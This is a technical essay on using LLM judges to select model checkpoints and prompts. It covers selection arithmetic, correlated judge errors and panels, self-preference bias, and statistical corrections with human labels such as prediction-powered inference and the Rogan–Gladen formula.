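Suppose the developer trains the candidates to pass. By the third premise, training can most easily fix a bad candidate's result by making that small change. In the worst case, every candidate passes but still only 10% are good. The 50% follows from the premises by arithmetic, but the 10% is a prediction about what training will do and could be wrong.

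However, training on the test may also produce more good candidates. If it raised their share from 10% to 60%, the test would no longer distinguish good from bad, but the developer would still be better off than with 50%. The writing results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* may be an example.

Another reply is that selection helps little when good candidates are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of candidates are good, and good candidates are only twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a candidate that passes has about a 2% chance of being good.

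In practice, developers also rarely draw candidates at random. They use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and they look for the highest score instead of stopping at the first candidate that passes. This makes selection more like training, as the repeated sweeps did.

The most serious objection for checkpoint selection is that candidates are often correlated. Suppose 10% of training runs are good throughout, the rest are bad throughout, and the test's errors on different checkpoints are independent. If the developer tests only the last checkpoint and it passes, the run has a 50% chance of being good. If the developer tests 20 checkpoints and keeps any that passes, 88% of bad runs will also supply one. The chance that the run is good is then

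0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.88) = 11%

After testing this many checkpoints, finding at least one that passes gives the developer almost no information about whether the run is good. The developer can recover that information by counting the passes, because a good run would have about 18 and a bad run about 2. If the judge makes the same mistake on every checkpoint, neither the extra tests nor the count adds any information.

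### How far one run's checkpoints fit the argument

In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the judge's scores do not affect the weights, so the resulting checkpoints meet an important condition of the argument. Preference leakage is a partial exception, since the training answers may be written in a style that a related judge favors.

The checkpoints violate the independence premise because neighbouring ones are nearly identical. This similarity limits both the possible gain and the possible harm from selection. The checkpoints also differ only slightly in quality. The argument therefore supports using a judge to choose once among such checkpoints, but its 50% and 10% are not estimates of how often this works.

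This argument offers little support for choosing a checkpoint with the same judge that supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, because every candidate has already been optimized against that judge.

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026), for example, the same judge supplied the reward, chose the checkpoint and scored the answers to the held-out questions. By that judge's scores, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 26.1% to 71.7%.

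Better evidence comes from four benchmarks with answer keys, where accuracy rose by 0.9, 2.8, 8.7 and 8.1 points. The model had evidently improved at more than scoring well with its judge, although the original model scored no better than guessing among four options on the last two benchmarks. These gains came from a single run, and we can't determine from them how much of the 46-point rise was real.

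### Prompt selection under other judges

Experiments on choosing prompts, which leave the model's weights unchanged, show that selection alone can cause severe overfitting if the search adapts to the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports that an optimizer rewriting a model's instructions converged on the wording its judge rewarded. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no more precise at the actual task. This is a field report with small test sets, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

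In other cases, the gains survived a change of judge. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, had Llama 3.3 choose between prompts by comparing pairs of answers, without using correct answers. They then took ten prompts from their method and ten from a rival method, and had five judges score the same stored answers from 1 to 5:

| Judge | New method | Rival method | Difference |
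|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, also used for selection | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

The advantage remained under all four other judges, though it should have disappeared if it had come only from Llama's own preferences. The judges scored with reference answers, which makes the result more convincing. Ten people also compared answers to 20 questions on which Llama had scored the two methods differently, and on average 87% of them agreed with Llama's choice.

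The same study shows why more comparisons don't make up for a poor judge. On a geometry task, Llama picked the correct answer only 59% of the time when two prompts gave different answers. Of 20 prompts, the one Llama ranked first stayed around sixth to eighth in true accuracy, however many rounds Llama judged. A perfect judge found the best prompt by the fourth round.

Lumer and colleagues also checked their research assistant with Claude Opus 4.8, a judge from another company. On 12 tasks, the improvement was 0.129 with this judge and 0.069 with the original judges. Twelve tasks are too few to show that the real gain was larger, but there was no sign that the gain depended on the original judges.

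The kind of feedback also mattered in their experiments. The optimizer's prompts improved scores on new topics by 0.075 when it received separate comments on links, relevance and factual support, but lowered them by 0.021 when it received only a single number. Each version was run twice, so this is tentative evidence that specific feedback can lead a search towards real improvements.

### How Meta chose versions of Llama 2

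Meta combined several of these safeguards in *Llama 2* (2023). It used its latest reward models to choose between candidate versions, although reward models also guided the training. To detect drift from human preferences, it added a second, more general reward model trained on public preference data. People then evaluated the major versions.

The team reported that its reward models did not diverge from human preferences, and suggested that regularly updating the reward models might have helped. In each round, it collected new human comparisons and retrained the reward models on them, so the model did not keep training against the same errors.

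## Checking one judge against another

A developer without human verdicts can repeat a comparison with a second judge. If both judges prefer checkpoint 8, the result seems safer, but how much safer depends on whether the judges make different mistakes.

### What a second judge can reveal

Suppose one judge puts checkpoint 8 six points ahead of checkpoint 5, and another puts it one point ahead. Each lead is the true difference in quality plus that judge's differential bias. Both judges scored the same answers, so subtracting one lead from the other removes the true difference:

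lead under judge 1 − lead under judge 2 = differential bias of judge 1 − differential bias of judge 2

Ignoring noise, the two biases differ by five points, so at least one judge is wrong by 2.5 points or more, but the developer can't tell which. If both judges had given checkpoint 8 a six-point lead, their biases would be equal, but they could both be zero or both be eight points. If they were eight points, checkpoint 8 would be two points worse.

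A second judge can expose a bias that the first judge doesn't share, such as self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. On average, a model ranked its own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. Measuring this required no answer key, but the method would miss any style that all eight models overrated.

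*Remembered as Brief* (2026) used two judges to check whether answers included critical information. The judges agreed on 78% of 39,195 items, with a kappa of 0.60. The GPT judge was stricter than the Qwen judge on every model, by 20 percentage points on one and 12 to 18 on the others. Switching judges could therefore change the gap between two models by up to 8 points. The researchers counted an item as missing only if both judges agreed. This makes the count conservative, but it does not show which judge was right about the gap.

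### The case for panels

A developer can also average the scores of several judges. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made the original case for such panels. On six datasets, a panel of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge, favored its members' own families less, and cost less than a seventh as much. Averaging dilutes each judge's favoritism. If one of three judges gives a model from its own family six undeserved points and the others give none, the model's average score rises by only two points.

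The hope that panels will also be more accurate depends on the judges making independent errors. Suppose each judge answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to the others'. A majority vote of three judges is then right 78% of the time, and a majority vote of nine 90%. When all nine agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 1 in 2,000.

*Decentralized Arena* (2026) used a panel of 66 models that judged one another, and the resulting rankings correlated up to 97% with human judgments. But many pairs of those models are easy to rank, so this is weak evidence that a panel can rank neighbouring checkpoints.

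### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the independence premise on nine models from seven families. In the main task, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each item, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The number of effective votes is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

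where k is the number of judges and the correlation measures how often two judges are wrong on the same items. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli compared the panel's accuracy with that of its best member, and with what independent judges of the same quality should achieve:

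| Task | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence relations, MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Sentence relations, SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| More plausible explanation, AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Better of two answers, RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

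This does not contradict the 2024 results, because a panel can beat its average member and still lose to its best one. A developer without labels also doesn't know which member is best. More worryingly, using different model families hardly helped. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93.

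Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the human annotators often disagreed too. But the panel provided only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of annotators chose the same label, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where the answers are less ambiguous and the task is closer to ordinary judging.

Adding many more judges made little difference. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes from 32 judges on the same three sets of sentences. The panel estimated how people's labels were divided about as well as two to four randomly chosen people did. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with weaker but less similar ones slightly improved accuracy, but the study used human labels to find those replacements.

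Whether judges share differential biases matters most when comparing checkpoints. Suppose each judge's differential bias has a standard deviation of 4 points across many pairs of checkpoints. Averaging nine independent judges would reduce it to 1.3 points. If the biases were as correlated as the errors on MNLI, the standard deviation would fall only to 2.7 points. Kohli measured errors on individual items, though, so the true figure for checkpoints could be higher or lower.

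### Changing the judge on 4,000 battles

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, by Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim, tests whether a conclusion is more trustworthy when a second judge confirms it. Han and Kim preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the judges' verdicts.

The researchers used 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles among nine systems. Each battle consists of a prompt, answers from two anonymous systems and one user's vote. Five judges from three companies compared every pair of answers in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie.

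| Judge | Kappa with voters | Tau with voters' ranking | Same result in both orders | Same result in three repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 89.4% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 87.6% | 84.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 83.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 78.5% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 85.8% | 100.0% |

The median tau was 0.67, although Han and Kim had predicted it would be above 0.8. The median kappa was low, at 0.22, partly because they kept only battles in which the user chose a winner, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement.

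With nine systems, tau is a coarse measure. A tau of 0.89 means that the judge reversed 2 of the 36 pairs, 0.67 means 6, and 0.17 means 15. Random errors could have produced each judge's tau, so the rankings alone don't prove that the judges were biased.

Haiku, a small and cheap model, matched the voters better than the two larger Claude models did. The larger models' judgments may depend more on correctness and less on presentation than those of casual users, but the study did not test this. A majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.78, lower than either of the two best judges alone.

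To test replication, Han and Kim used the three low-cost judges, one from each company. They looked at the 23 pairs of systems for which the human votes clearly favored one side, and counted how often the judges also reached a clear conclusion:

| Judges | Clear conclusions | Same as voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
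| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

Precision is the share of clear conclusions that match the voters'. It averaged 0.80 for single judges and 0.90 for pairs of judges, but the whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree didn't improve precision, and both made the same one mistake. The filtering also meant that pairs that included Luna reached a conclusion on only 35% of the comparisons.

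A developer without human votes would notice that Luna often disagreed with the other two, but could not be sure which side was wrong. Collecting more verdicts would not have settled it. On 22 of the 23 pairs that voters decided by at least 10 points, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably found the voters' choice with 25 verdicts. With up to 100 verdicts, Sonnet still failed on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16.

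### Which companies' systems the judges favored

Han and Kim also measured how much higher or lower each judge scored a company's systems than the voters did. These are the differences in percentage points, with a tie worth half a win:

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
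| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favored their own company's systems, but Haiku did the opposite. Luna, an OpenAI model, favored Anthropic's systems more than any other judge did. Choosing a judge from a different company would therefore not have reliably avoided bias.

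Siding with the majority of judges would not have been reliable either. Three of the five judges rated Anthropic's systems higher than the voters did. All five rated Mistral's and Alibaba's systems lower than the voters did, so comparing the judges with one another would not have revealed the difference.

These results have important limits. Luna ran with reasoning off, while Opus and Sonnet used a low reasoning setting, so this difference may explain Luna's poor performance. The benefit of replication depends entirely on that judge. Han and Kim also dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results, although they give a logistical reason.

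### When every judge disagrees with the voter

In battles where none of the three low-cost judges called a tie, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements had been independent, the rate would have been 3.5%.

These shared disagreements don't prove that the judges share a bias, because each battle has only one vote. Suppose 15% of voters choose the answer that most people would reject. Three perfect judges would then all disagree with the voter on the same 15% of battles, while the independence calculation would predict only 0.3%. Voter noise probably explains a good part of the result, since it averages out when comparing pairs of systems, and the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion among the 23 pairs.

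In September, Arena (2026), the company that runs Chatbot Arena, reported that LLM judges pick their own responses 70% more often than people pick them. Han and Kim report that Arena had twelve models judge 1,460 English battles from 2026, in which a person had compared two responses and voted. Even when all twelve models chose the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

Voter noise alone could explain this only if voters disagree with each other very often. If the judges had always chosen the most popular answer, a 60.6% match would mean that two voters shown the same battle agreed at most 61% of the time. Ouyang's trained labelers agreed about 73% of the time. Casual users may well agree less often, but the twelve judges probably also share some preferences that voters don't.

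In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) had 678 marketing professionals and three LLM judges from different companies compare advertising ideas from 16 models. The best model was expected to beat the worst only 61% of the time, so the task was more like comparing checkpoints than most benchmarks are. The correlation between the judges' rankings and the professionals' ranged from 0.04 to 0.63, depending on the judge, its instructions and the type of idea. All three judges often ranked OpenAI's o3 near the top, while the professionals ranked it near the middle.

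Judges agree much more when they have reference answers. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), three judges from three companies graded five models on visual reasoning, using the same rubrics and reference answers. The judges ranked the models identically and differed mainly in strictness.

### Tests where the right verdict is known

A developer can also test a judge where the correct behavior is known in advance. For example, the judge should give the same verdict when it sees the same answers again or in the opposite order. Han and Kim's results show that these tests can give a developer reason to doubt a judge but can't identify the best one. Luna was the least consistent judge on both tests and also matched the voters worst. But Opus was the most consistent when the order changed, and Haiku matched the voters much better than Opus did.

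Rewriting an answer without changing its content is a harder test of a judge, whose verdict should stay the same. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University in which GPT-4o reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases when answers were in a comprehensive list format. The average reversal rate across five presentation features was 28.6%. A developer who runs this test should also have the judge compare the original pairs twice, because some verdicts change even without a rewrite.

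In a degraded-answer test, the developer damages a good answer and checks whether the judge prefers the original. The developer might cut off the ending, remove a safety warning, change a number or substitute an answer to another question. People easily spot an answer to another question. On *RSI Arena* (2026), a site where visitors compared models, voters passed 100 of the 102 attention checks that used off-topic answers. A judge that does much worse on such a test is unsuitable, but one that passes may still miss the subtle differences between neighbouring checkpoints.

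The test is more useful if the developer damages answers from both an early and a late checkpoint. Suppose the judge catches 95% of the damaged early answers but only 80% of the damaged late ones, perhaps because the late ones sound more polished. If 40% of each checkpoint's ordinary answers are bad, and the judge misses them at the same rates, the late checkpoint gains an undeserved lead of 0.40 × 15 = 6 points over the early one. This is a rough estimate, because real mistakes may be harder or easier to notice than artificial ones.

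### Screening judges for a dental coach

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) combined several of these checks to choose a judge and a model for coaching dental hygiene students. They fine-tuned two small models, Granite and Qwen, on three amounts of training data. Five judges then scored the answers to 200 new scenarios on seven qualities, including correctness, safety and relevance. Three judges ran on local computers, and the other two were the commercial models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

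The procedure has six stages:

1. Decide which qualities a judge can score.
2. Check for missing, invalid or constant scores.
3. Compare the local judges with the commercial ones.
4. Test whether judges favor related models.
5. Check whether the choice of model depends on the judge.
6. Compare the judges with human experts.

The second stage included a natural version of the degraded-answer test. In 35 answers, the Qwen coach failed to stop and produced repeated or unrelated text until it reached the length limit. On a scale from 0 to 1, four judges scored these answers 0.37 to 0.55 points lower for relevance than normal answers. The local Granite judge scored them only 0.01 lower.

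GPT-6.1 Sol gave the faulty answers slightly higher scores for completeness. This may not be a failure, though DeShong and colleagues call it one. In nearly all of these answers, the unwanted text came after the coaching feedback, so the feedback itself could have been complete.

In the third stage, two local judges passed the test for six of the seven qualities because their agreement with the commercial judges was not clearly lower than the commercial judges' agreement with each other. That standard was fairly easy to meet because the commercial judges' correlations with each other were only 0.34 to 0.58, and a small sample makes it harder to show that a judge falls below it.

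No judge met the criterion for favoring a related model. But the judges differed on how often the Qwen coach invented facts, from 4.5% of answers according to the Granite judge to 39% according to GPT-6.1 Sol. Across both coaches, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39 answers that no other judge did. An expert would have to check those answers to tell whether it caught mistakes that the others missed or raised false alarms.

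The judges did not clearly separate the two coaches on any quality. The Granite coach had the better average in 29 of the 35 combinations of judge and quality, or 26 after the researchers removed the faulty answers. They chose it for expert review partly because it always stopped properly, which a developer can check without a judge. They have not yet done the sixth stage, so nobody knows whether the screening chose a good judge.

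### Keeping one judge out of the system

Laura Dietz makes a more general objection in *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*. After researchers show that a judge agrees with people on existing systems, developers use it to filter training data, rank results or provide rewards. The new systems share the judge's preferences, so its scores increasingly measure how closely a system imitates the judge. The earlier evidence of agreement no longer applies, because it came from systems built without the judge.

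Dietz illustrates the circularity with BM25, a keyword search method. If researchers define the relevant documents as BM25's top 20 results, BM25 gets a perfect score, however bad those results are.

Dietz argues that panels, different instructions and judges from other companies don't solve this problem, because developers can build anything the evaluator uses into the system as well. For example, a team can train against a whole panel. She accepts using judges this way and notes that it often improves systems in people's judgment, but she objects to measuring the improvement with the same kind of judge.

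A team can address part of this objection by holding out a judge. Dietz's argument is about what developers can do, but a team can choose not to use a particular judge for training, checkpoint selection or prompt writing. The checkpoint then can't have been chosen for that judge's individual mistakes. Rescoring the selected prompts with other companies' judges, as Wu and colleagues did, works the same way.

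A held-out judge protects only partly against the selection judge's bias, because the two may share mistakes. Suppose the selection judge gives the selected checkpoint 4 undeserved points, and the two judges' biases are equally large on average with a correlation of 0.4. The held-out judge will then give the checkpoint about 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 undeserved points on average. It is a useful warning if the checkpoint's lead disappears under the held-out judge, but a lead that remains may still be partly due to shared bias.

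A second judge counts as held out only if its scores don't influence the choice of checkpoint. If the first checkpoint fails and the developer tries others until one passes, the second judge has become another selection judge. The developer should therefore settle the second judge's instructions in advance and run it only after choosing the checkpoint.

*Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) applies similar discipline to human labels. The project tests judges on new systems from research competitions, and the organizers keep the human assessments secret until the evaluation cycle ends so that developers cannot tune a judge to them before it is tested. Dietz, one of the researchers, recommends collecting new human judgments on the current systems in every cycle, because nobody can build verdicts into a system before the answers being judged exist.

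## Correcting a judge with a small set of human labels

A development team can measure the judge's bias if it has a few hundred human verdicts on answers from its own checkpoints. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that a small labeled set alone gives a noisy estimate, while judge scores alone give a biased one. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, combines the two. Statisticians named the method in 2023, but Dorner and colleagues point out that researchers had used an essentially equivalent one in 2018 to correct word-overlap metrics such as BLEU. The 2018 correction helped only about as much as having 10% more human labels.

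### Subtracting the judge's error

Suppose a judge passes or fails two checkpoints' answers to 10,000 prompts, and checkpoint 8 passes 4 points more often than checkpoint 5. The developer draws another 400 prompts at random from the same source, and this time people pass or fail both answers as well. On these 400 prompts, the judge puts checkpoint 8 ahead by 4.5 points, but people put it behind by 1 point. The judge has overstated the lead by 5.5 points, so the corrected lead is 4 − 5.5 = −1.5 points. In general,

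corrected lead = judge's lead on the unlabeled prompts − (judge's lead − people's lead) on the labeled prompts

If the labeled prompts are a random sample, this estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is. It corrects the lead directly because the choice of checkpoint depends on the lead.

The subtraction also adds some of the judge's noise. With plenty of unlabeled prompts, the variance of the corrected lead is

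Var(people's difference − judge's difference) / number of labeled prompts

where each difference is checkpoint 8's result minus checkpoint 5's on one prompt. Let r be the correlation between the two differences. If they vary equally and r is 0.5, this variance is the same as for people's verdicts alone, so the judge has contributed nothing. If r is lower, using the judge makes the estimate worse.

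The usual remedy is to give the judge a weight w:

corrected lead = people's lead on the labeled prompts + w × (judge's lead on the unlabeled prompts − judge's lead on the labeled prompts)

With w = 0.5, the example gives −1 + 0.5 × (4 − 4.5) = −1.25 points. The judge gave checkpoint 8 a slightly larger lead on the labeled prompts than elsewhere, which suggests that those prompts slightly favored it, so the formula lowers the human estimate a little. The best weight is the covariance of the human and judge differences divided by the variance of the judge differences. If the judge differences are uncorrelated with the human ones, the weight is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

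*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested the plain and weighted corrections on pairs of web-browsing agents with expert labels. With 80 labeled tasks, the 95% interval for the difference between two agents averaged 15.8 points wide without a judge, 17.6 with the plain correction and 13.8 with the weighted one. The weighted intervals contained the true difference about 94% of the time, compared with 77% for intervals based only on the judge. With 20 labeled tasks, the weighted intervals were somewhat too narrow and contained the true difference 90% of the time.

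### How many labels the judge saves

With the best weight and plentiful judge scores, the variance falls to 1 − r² times what human labels alone would give. The labels are therefore worth more by a factor of

1 / (1 − r²)

| Correlation between judge and people (r) | Each human label is worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 labels |
| 0.5 | 1.33 labels |
| 0.7 | 1.96 labels |
| 0.9 | 5.26 labels |

The factor of 1.33 for r = 0.5 applies only when unlabeled prompts far outnumber labeled ones. If the developer has equal numbers of each, the factor falls to 1.14.

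Typical agreement rates reduce the number of human labels needed only modestly. If wins and losses against a baseline are equally common and the judge misjudges both equally often, r is twice the agreement rate minus 1. An agreement rate of 80% then gives r = 0.6 and a factor of 1.56. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched 68.34% of human preferences in a set of chatbot comparisons, which would give a factor of only 1.16.

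A judge can also agree often with human labels without reducing the number of labels needed. If 90% of a checkpoint's answers are good, a judge that passes 90% of answers at random has no bias and 82% agreement, as in the earlier kappa example, but its verdicts carry no information about which answers are good.

### The factor-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can at most double the value of human labels when it is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Their theorem treats each answer as good or bad, and compares the judge's agreement with the truth to the model's share of good answers. A short derivation starts from this identity, where p and q are again the judge's true-positive and true-negative rates:

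r² = (p + q − 1) × (share of passed answers that are good − share of failed answers that are good)

The first bracket cannot exceed 1. For the second, if 80 of 100 answers are good, a judge no more accurate than the model makes at least 20 mistakes. If it correctly fails k of the 20 bad answers, it wrongly passes the other 20 − k, so at least k of its mistakes must be good answers that it failed. At least half of the answers it fails are therefore good, and the second bracket is at most 0.5. So r² is at most 0.5, and 1 / (1 − r²) is at most 2.

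The theorem also assumes that the judge is right at least half the time, so it doesn't cover a judge that is informative because it is reliably wrong. It further assumes that the developer chooses the labeled prompts at random and uses an unbiased estimate. Under those conditions, Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method beats weighted PPI, so switching to one would not get around the limit.

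The limit rises when judging is easier than answering. In an extension to graded scores, each human label could be worth up to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model. Win rates can also fall outside the theorem, because the judge can count as more accurate than the model. This happens when, for example, a checkpoint beats its baseline half the time and the judge agrees with people 80% of the time, though the factor in that example was only 1.56.

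Real judges usually did worse than the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor on the MMLU knowledge test, using leading models of 2024 as judges. It stayed below two, often far below, except when the judges evaluated Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and expert verdicts as the ground truth, the factor came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it.

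Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, this raised the factor slightly above two for a model about 5 points less accurate, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.

### Two similar versions leave the judge less to add

These factors are for a single model's score. For the difference between two versions of a model, the judge usually helps less, because the versions succeed and fail on mostly the same prompts. Li derives the relationship for a judge with the same error rates on both versions:

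extra value for a difference = extra value for a single score × (1 − correlation of true outcomes) / (1 − correlation of judge errors)

Suppose the judge makes each human label worth 1.64 labels when estimating a single version's score, a gain of 0.64. If the two versions' true outcomes have a correlation of 0.7 and the judge's errors on them have a correlation of 0.2, the gain when estimating the difference between their scores is only 0.64 × 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.24. Testing both versions on the same prompts is still the better design, but the judge improves that comparison less than it improves a single score.

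For the web agents, the factor averaged 1.64 for single scores and 1.30 for differences. Li's main data came from 35 coding agents, including 20 pairs of successive versions. Three judges scored the agents on 250 software issues, and automated tests supplied the true outcomes. With 80 labeled issues, adding the judge narrowed the interval for a difference by only 5%.

### Two points take thousands of labels

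Suppose people would pass one checkpoint's answer and fail the other's on 20% of prompts. The difference is then +1 or −1 on those prompts and 0 on the rest, so its variance is about 0.20. For a 2-point gap to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 1 point:

√(0.20 / n) = 0.01, so n = 2,000

With a judge at r = 0.5, the developer needs 2,000 × 0.75 = 1,500 labeled prompts, and people must assess both checkpoints' answers to each one.

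| True gap | Labeled prompts, people alone | With a judge, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80 | 60 |
| 5 points | 320 | 240 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 point | 8,000 | 6,000 |

These are minimum figures. Even with 2,000 labels, the observed gap would fall below two standard errors about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting the gap requires about twice as many labels.

A small labeled set is much better at exposing a badly biased judge than at ranking two close checkpoints. In the example with 400 labels, the judge overstated checkpoint 8's lead by 5.5 points. Under the variance assumed here for the differences, that figure has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the judge is probably biased in checkpoint 8's favor. The corrected lead of −1.25 points has a standard error of about 1.9, so the developer still doesn't know which checkpoint is better. About 80 labels would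 be enough to detect a 10-point differential bias.

This suggests spending a small labeling budget on one comparison, such as the checkpoint the judge scores highest against the last checkpoint. Dividing 400 labeled prompts among 20 checkpoints would leave only 20 prompts per checkpoint and bring back selection optimism. Buying thousands of labels to distinguish neighbouring checkpoints is hard to justify when even selecting with full answer keys gave no clear average gain over using the last checkpoint.

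### Borrowing error rates from another checkpoint

A tempting economy is to measure the judge's error rates once and apply them to every later checkpoint. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction from medical testing that makes this possible, the Rogan–Gladen formula:

corrected score = (judge's score + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

If a judge passes 90% of good answers (p = 0.90) and fails 80% of bad ones (q = 0.80), and it passes 62% of a checkpoint's answers, the corrected score is (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 60%. Lee and colleagues add a confidence interval that accounts for the sampling of test prompts and the uncertainty in p and q. Their method starts with a pilot of about ten good and ten bad answers, then collects more labels of whichever kind would narrow the interval most.

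In their example, p = 0.9, q = 0.7, the judge passes 30% of answers, and about 200 labels make the interval less than 10 points wide. But a judge with q = 0.7 passes 30% of answers even when all of them are bad, so the example describes a model with a true score near zero. For a true score of 50%, their variance formula gives about 640 labels for a 10-point interval, split evenly between good and bad answers. Using human labels alone would take about 384, and weighted PPI about 240.

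The Rogan–Gladen formula has an advantage over ordinary PPI when the share of good answers differs between the labeled set and the test set, for example because the developer deliberately included more bad answers in the labeled set. Ordinary PPI can then become biased, while the Rogan–Gladen formula remains valid as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both sets.

A developer cannot assume that the judge's error rates are equal across checkpoints. In the earlier example, the judge passed more of checkpoint B's bad answers than checkpoint A's. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates on A gives 60% for A and 66% for B. B's false lead grows from 4 points to 6 because the correction magnifies all differences between the scores, including those caused by bias.

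Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how bad this can get with real answers. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the leads that four methods gave Gemma:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
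| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Weighted PPI, each model's own labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The intervals for the first two methods excluded zero, so either method would have led to a confident but wrong conclusion. The third method's intervals were at least about 100 points wide. Only PPI got the direction right, but it overstated the lead by 9 or 10 points. Both judges were poor at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so PPI relied mostly on the labeled questions, which may have favored Gemma by chance.

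Fiedler recommends publishing p and q for each model, with intervals, and saying whether the models shared a set of labels. If p + q − 1 is low or clearly differs between the models, the developer should make a weaker claim instead of looking for an estimator that gives a better answer.

Li found the same problem between successive versions of coding agents. Using the old version's error rates to correct the new version's score increased the average error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. The judges accepted more failed patches from stronger agents than from weaker ones attempting the same issues, so correcting with the error rates of an older, weaker version left the new version's score too high. In one upgrade, the tests showed a change of −0.4 points, while two of the judges reported gains of 8.0 and 9.6.

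*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses past human comparisons of older models to estimate how each judge's verdicts differ from people's, based on features such as length and formatting. It then adjusts the judges' verdicts on a new model that nobody has rated. This could help with a trait that earlier checkpoints already showed, but a new checkpoint may score well because of a weakness in the judges that none of the features capture.

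### Choosing which prompts people label

Random labeling wastes effort on prompts that cannot distinguish the checkpoints. If two checkpoints give word-for-word identical answers to 40% of prompts, the difference on those prompts is zero and they need no human labels. In the example above, labeling only the other 60% would reduce the number of prompts to label from 2,000 to 1,200.

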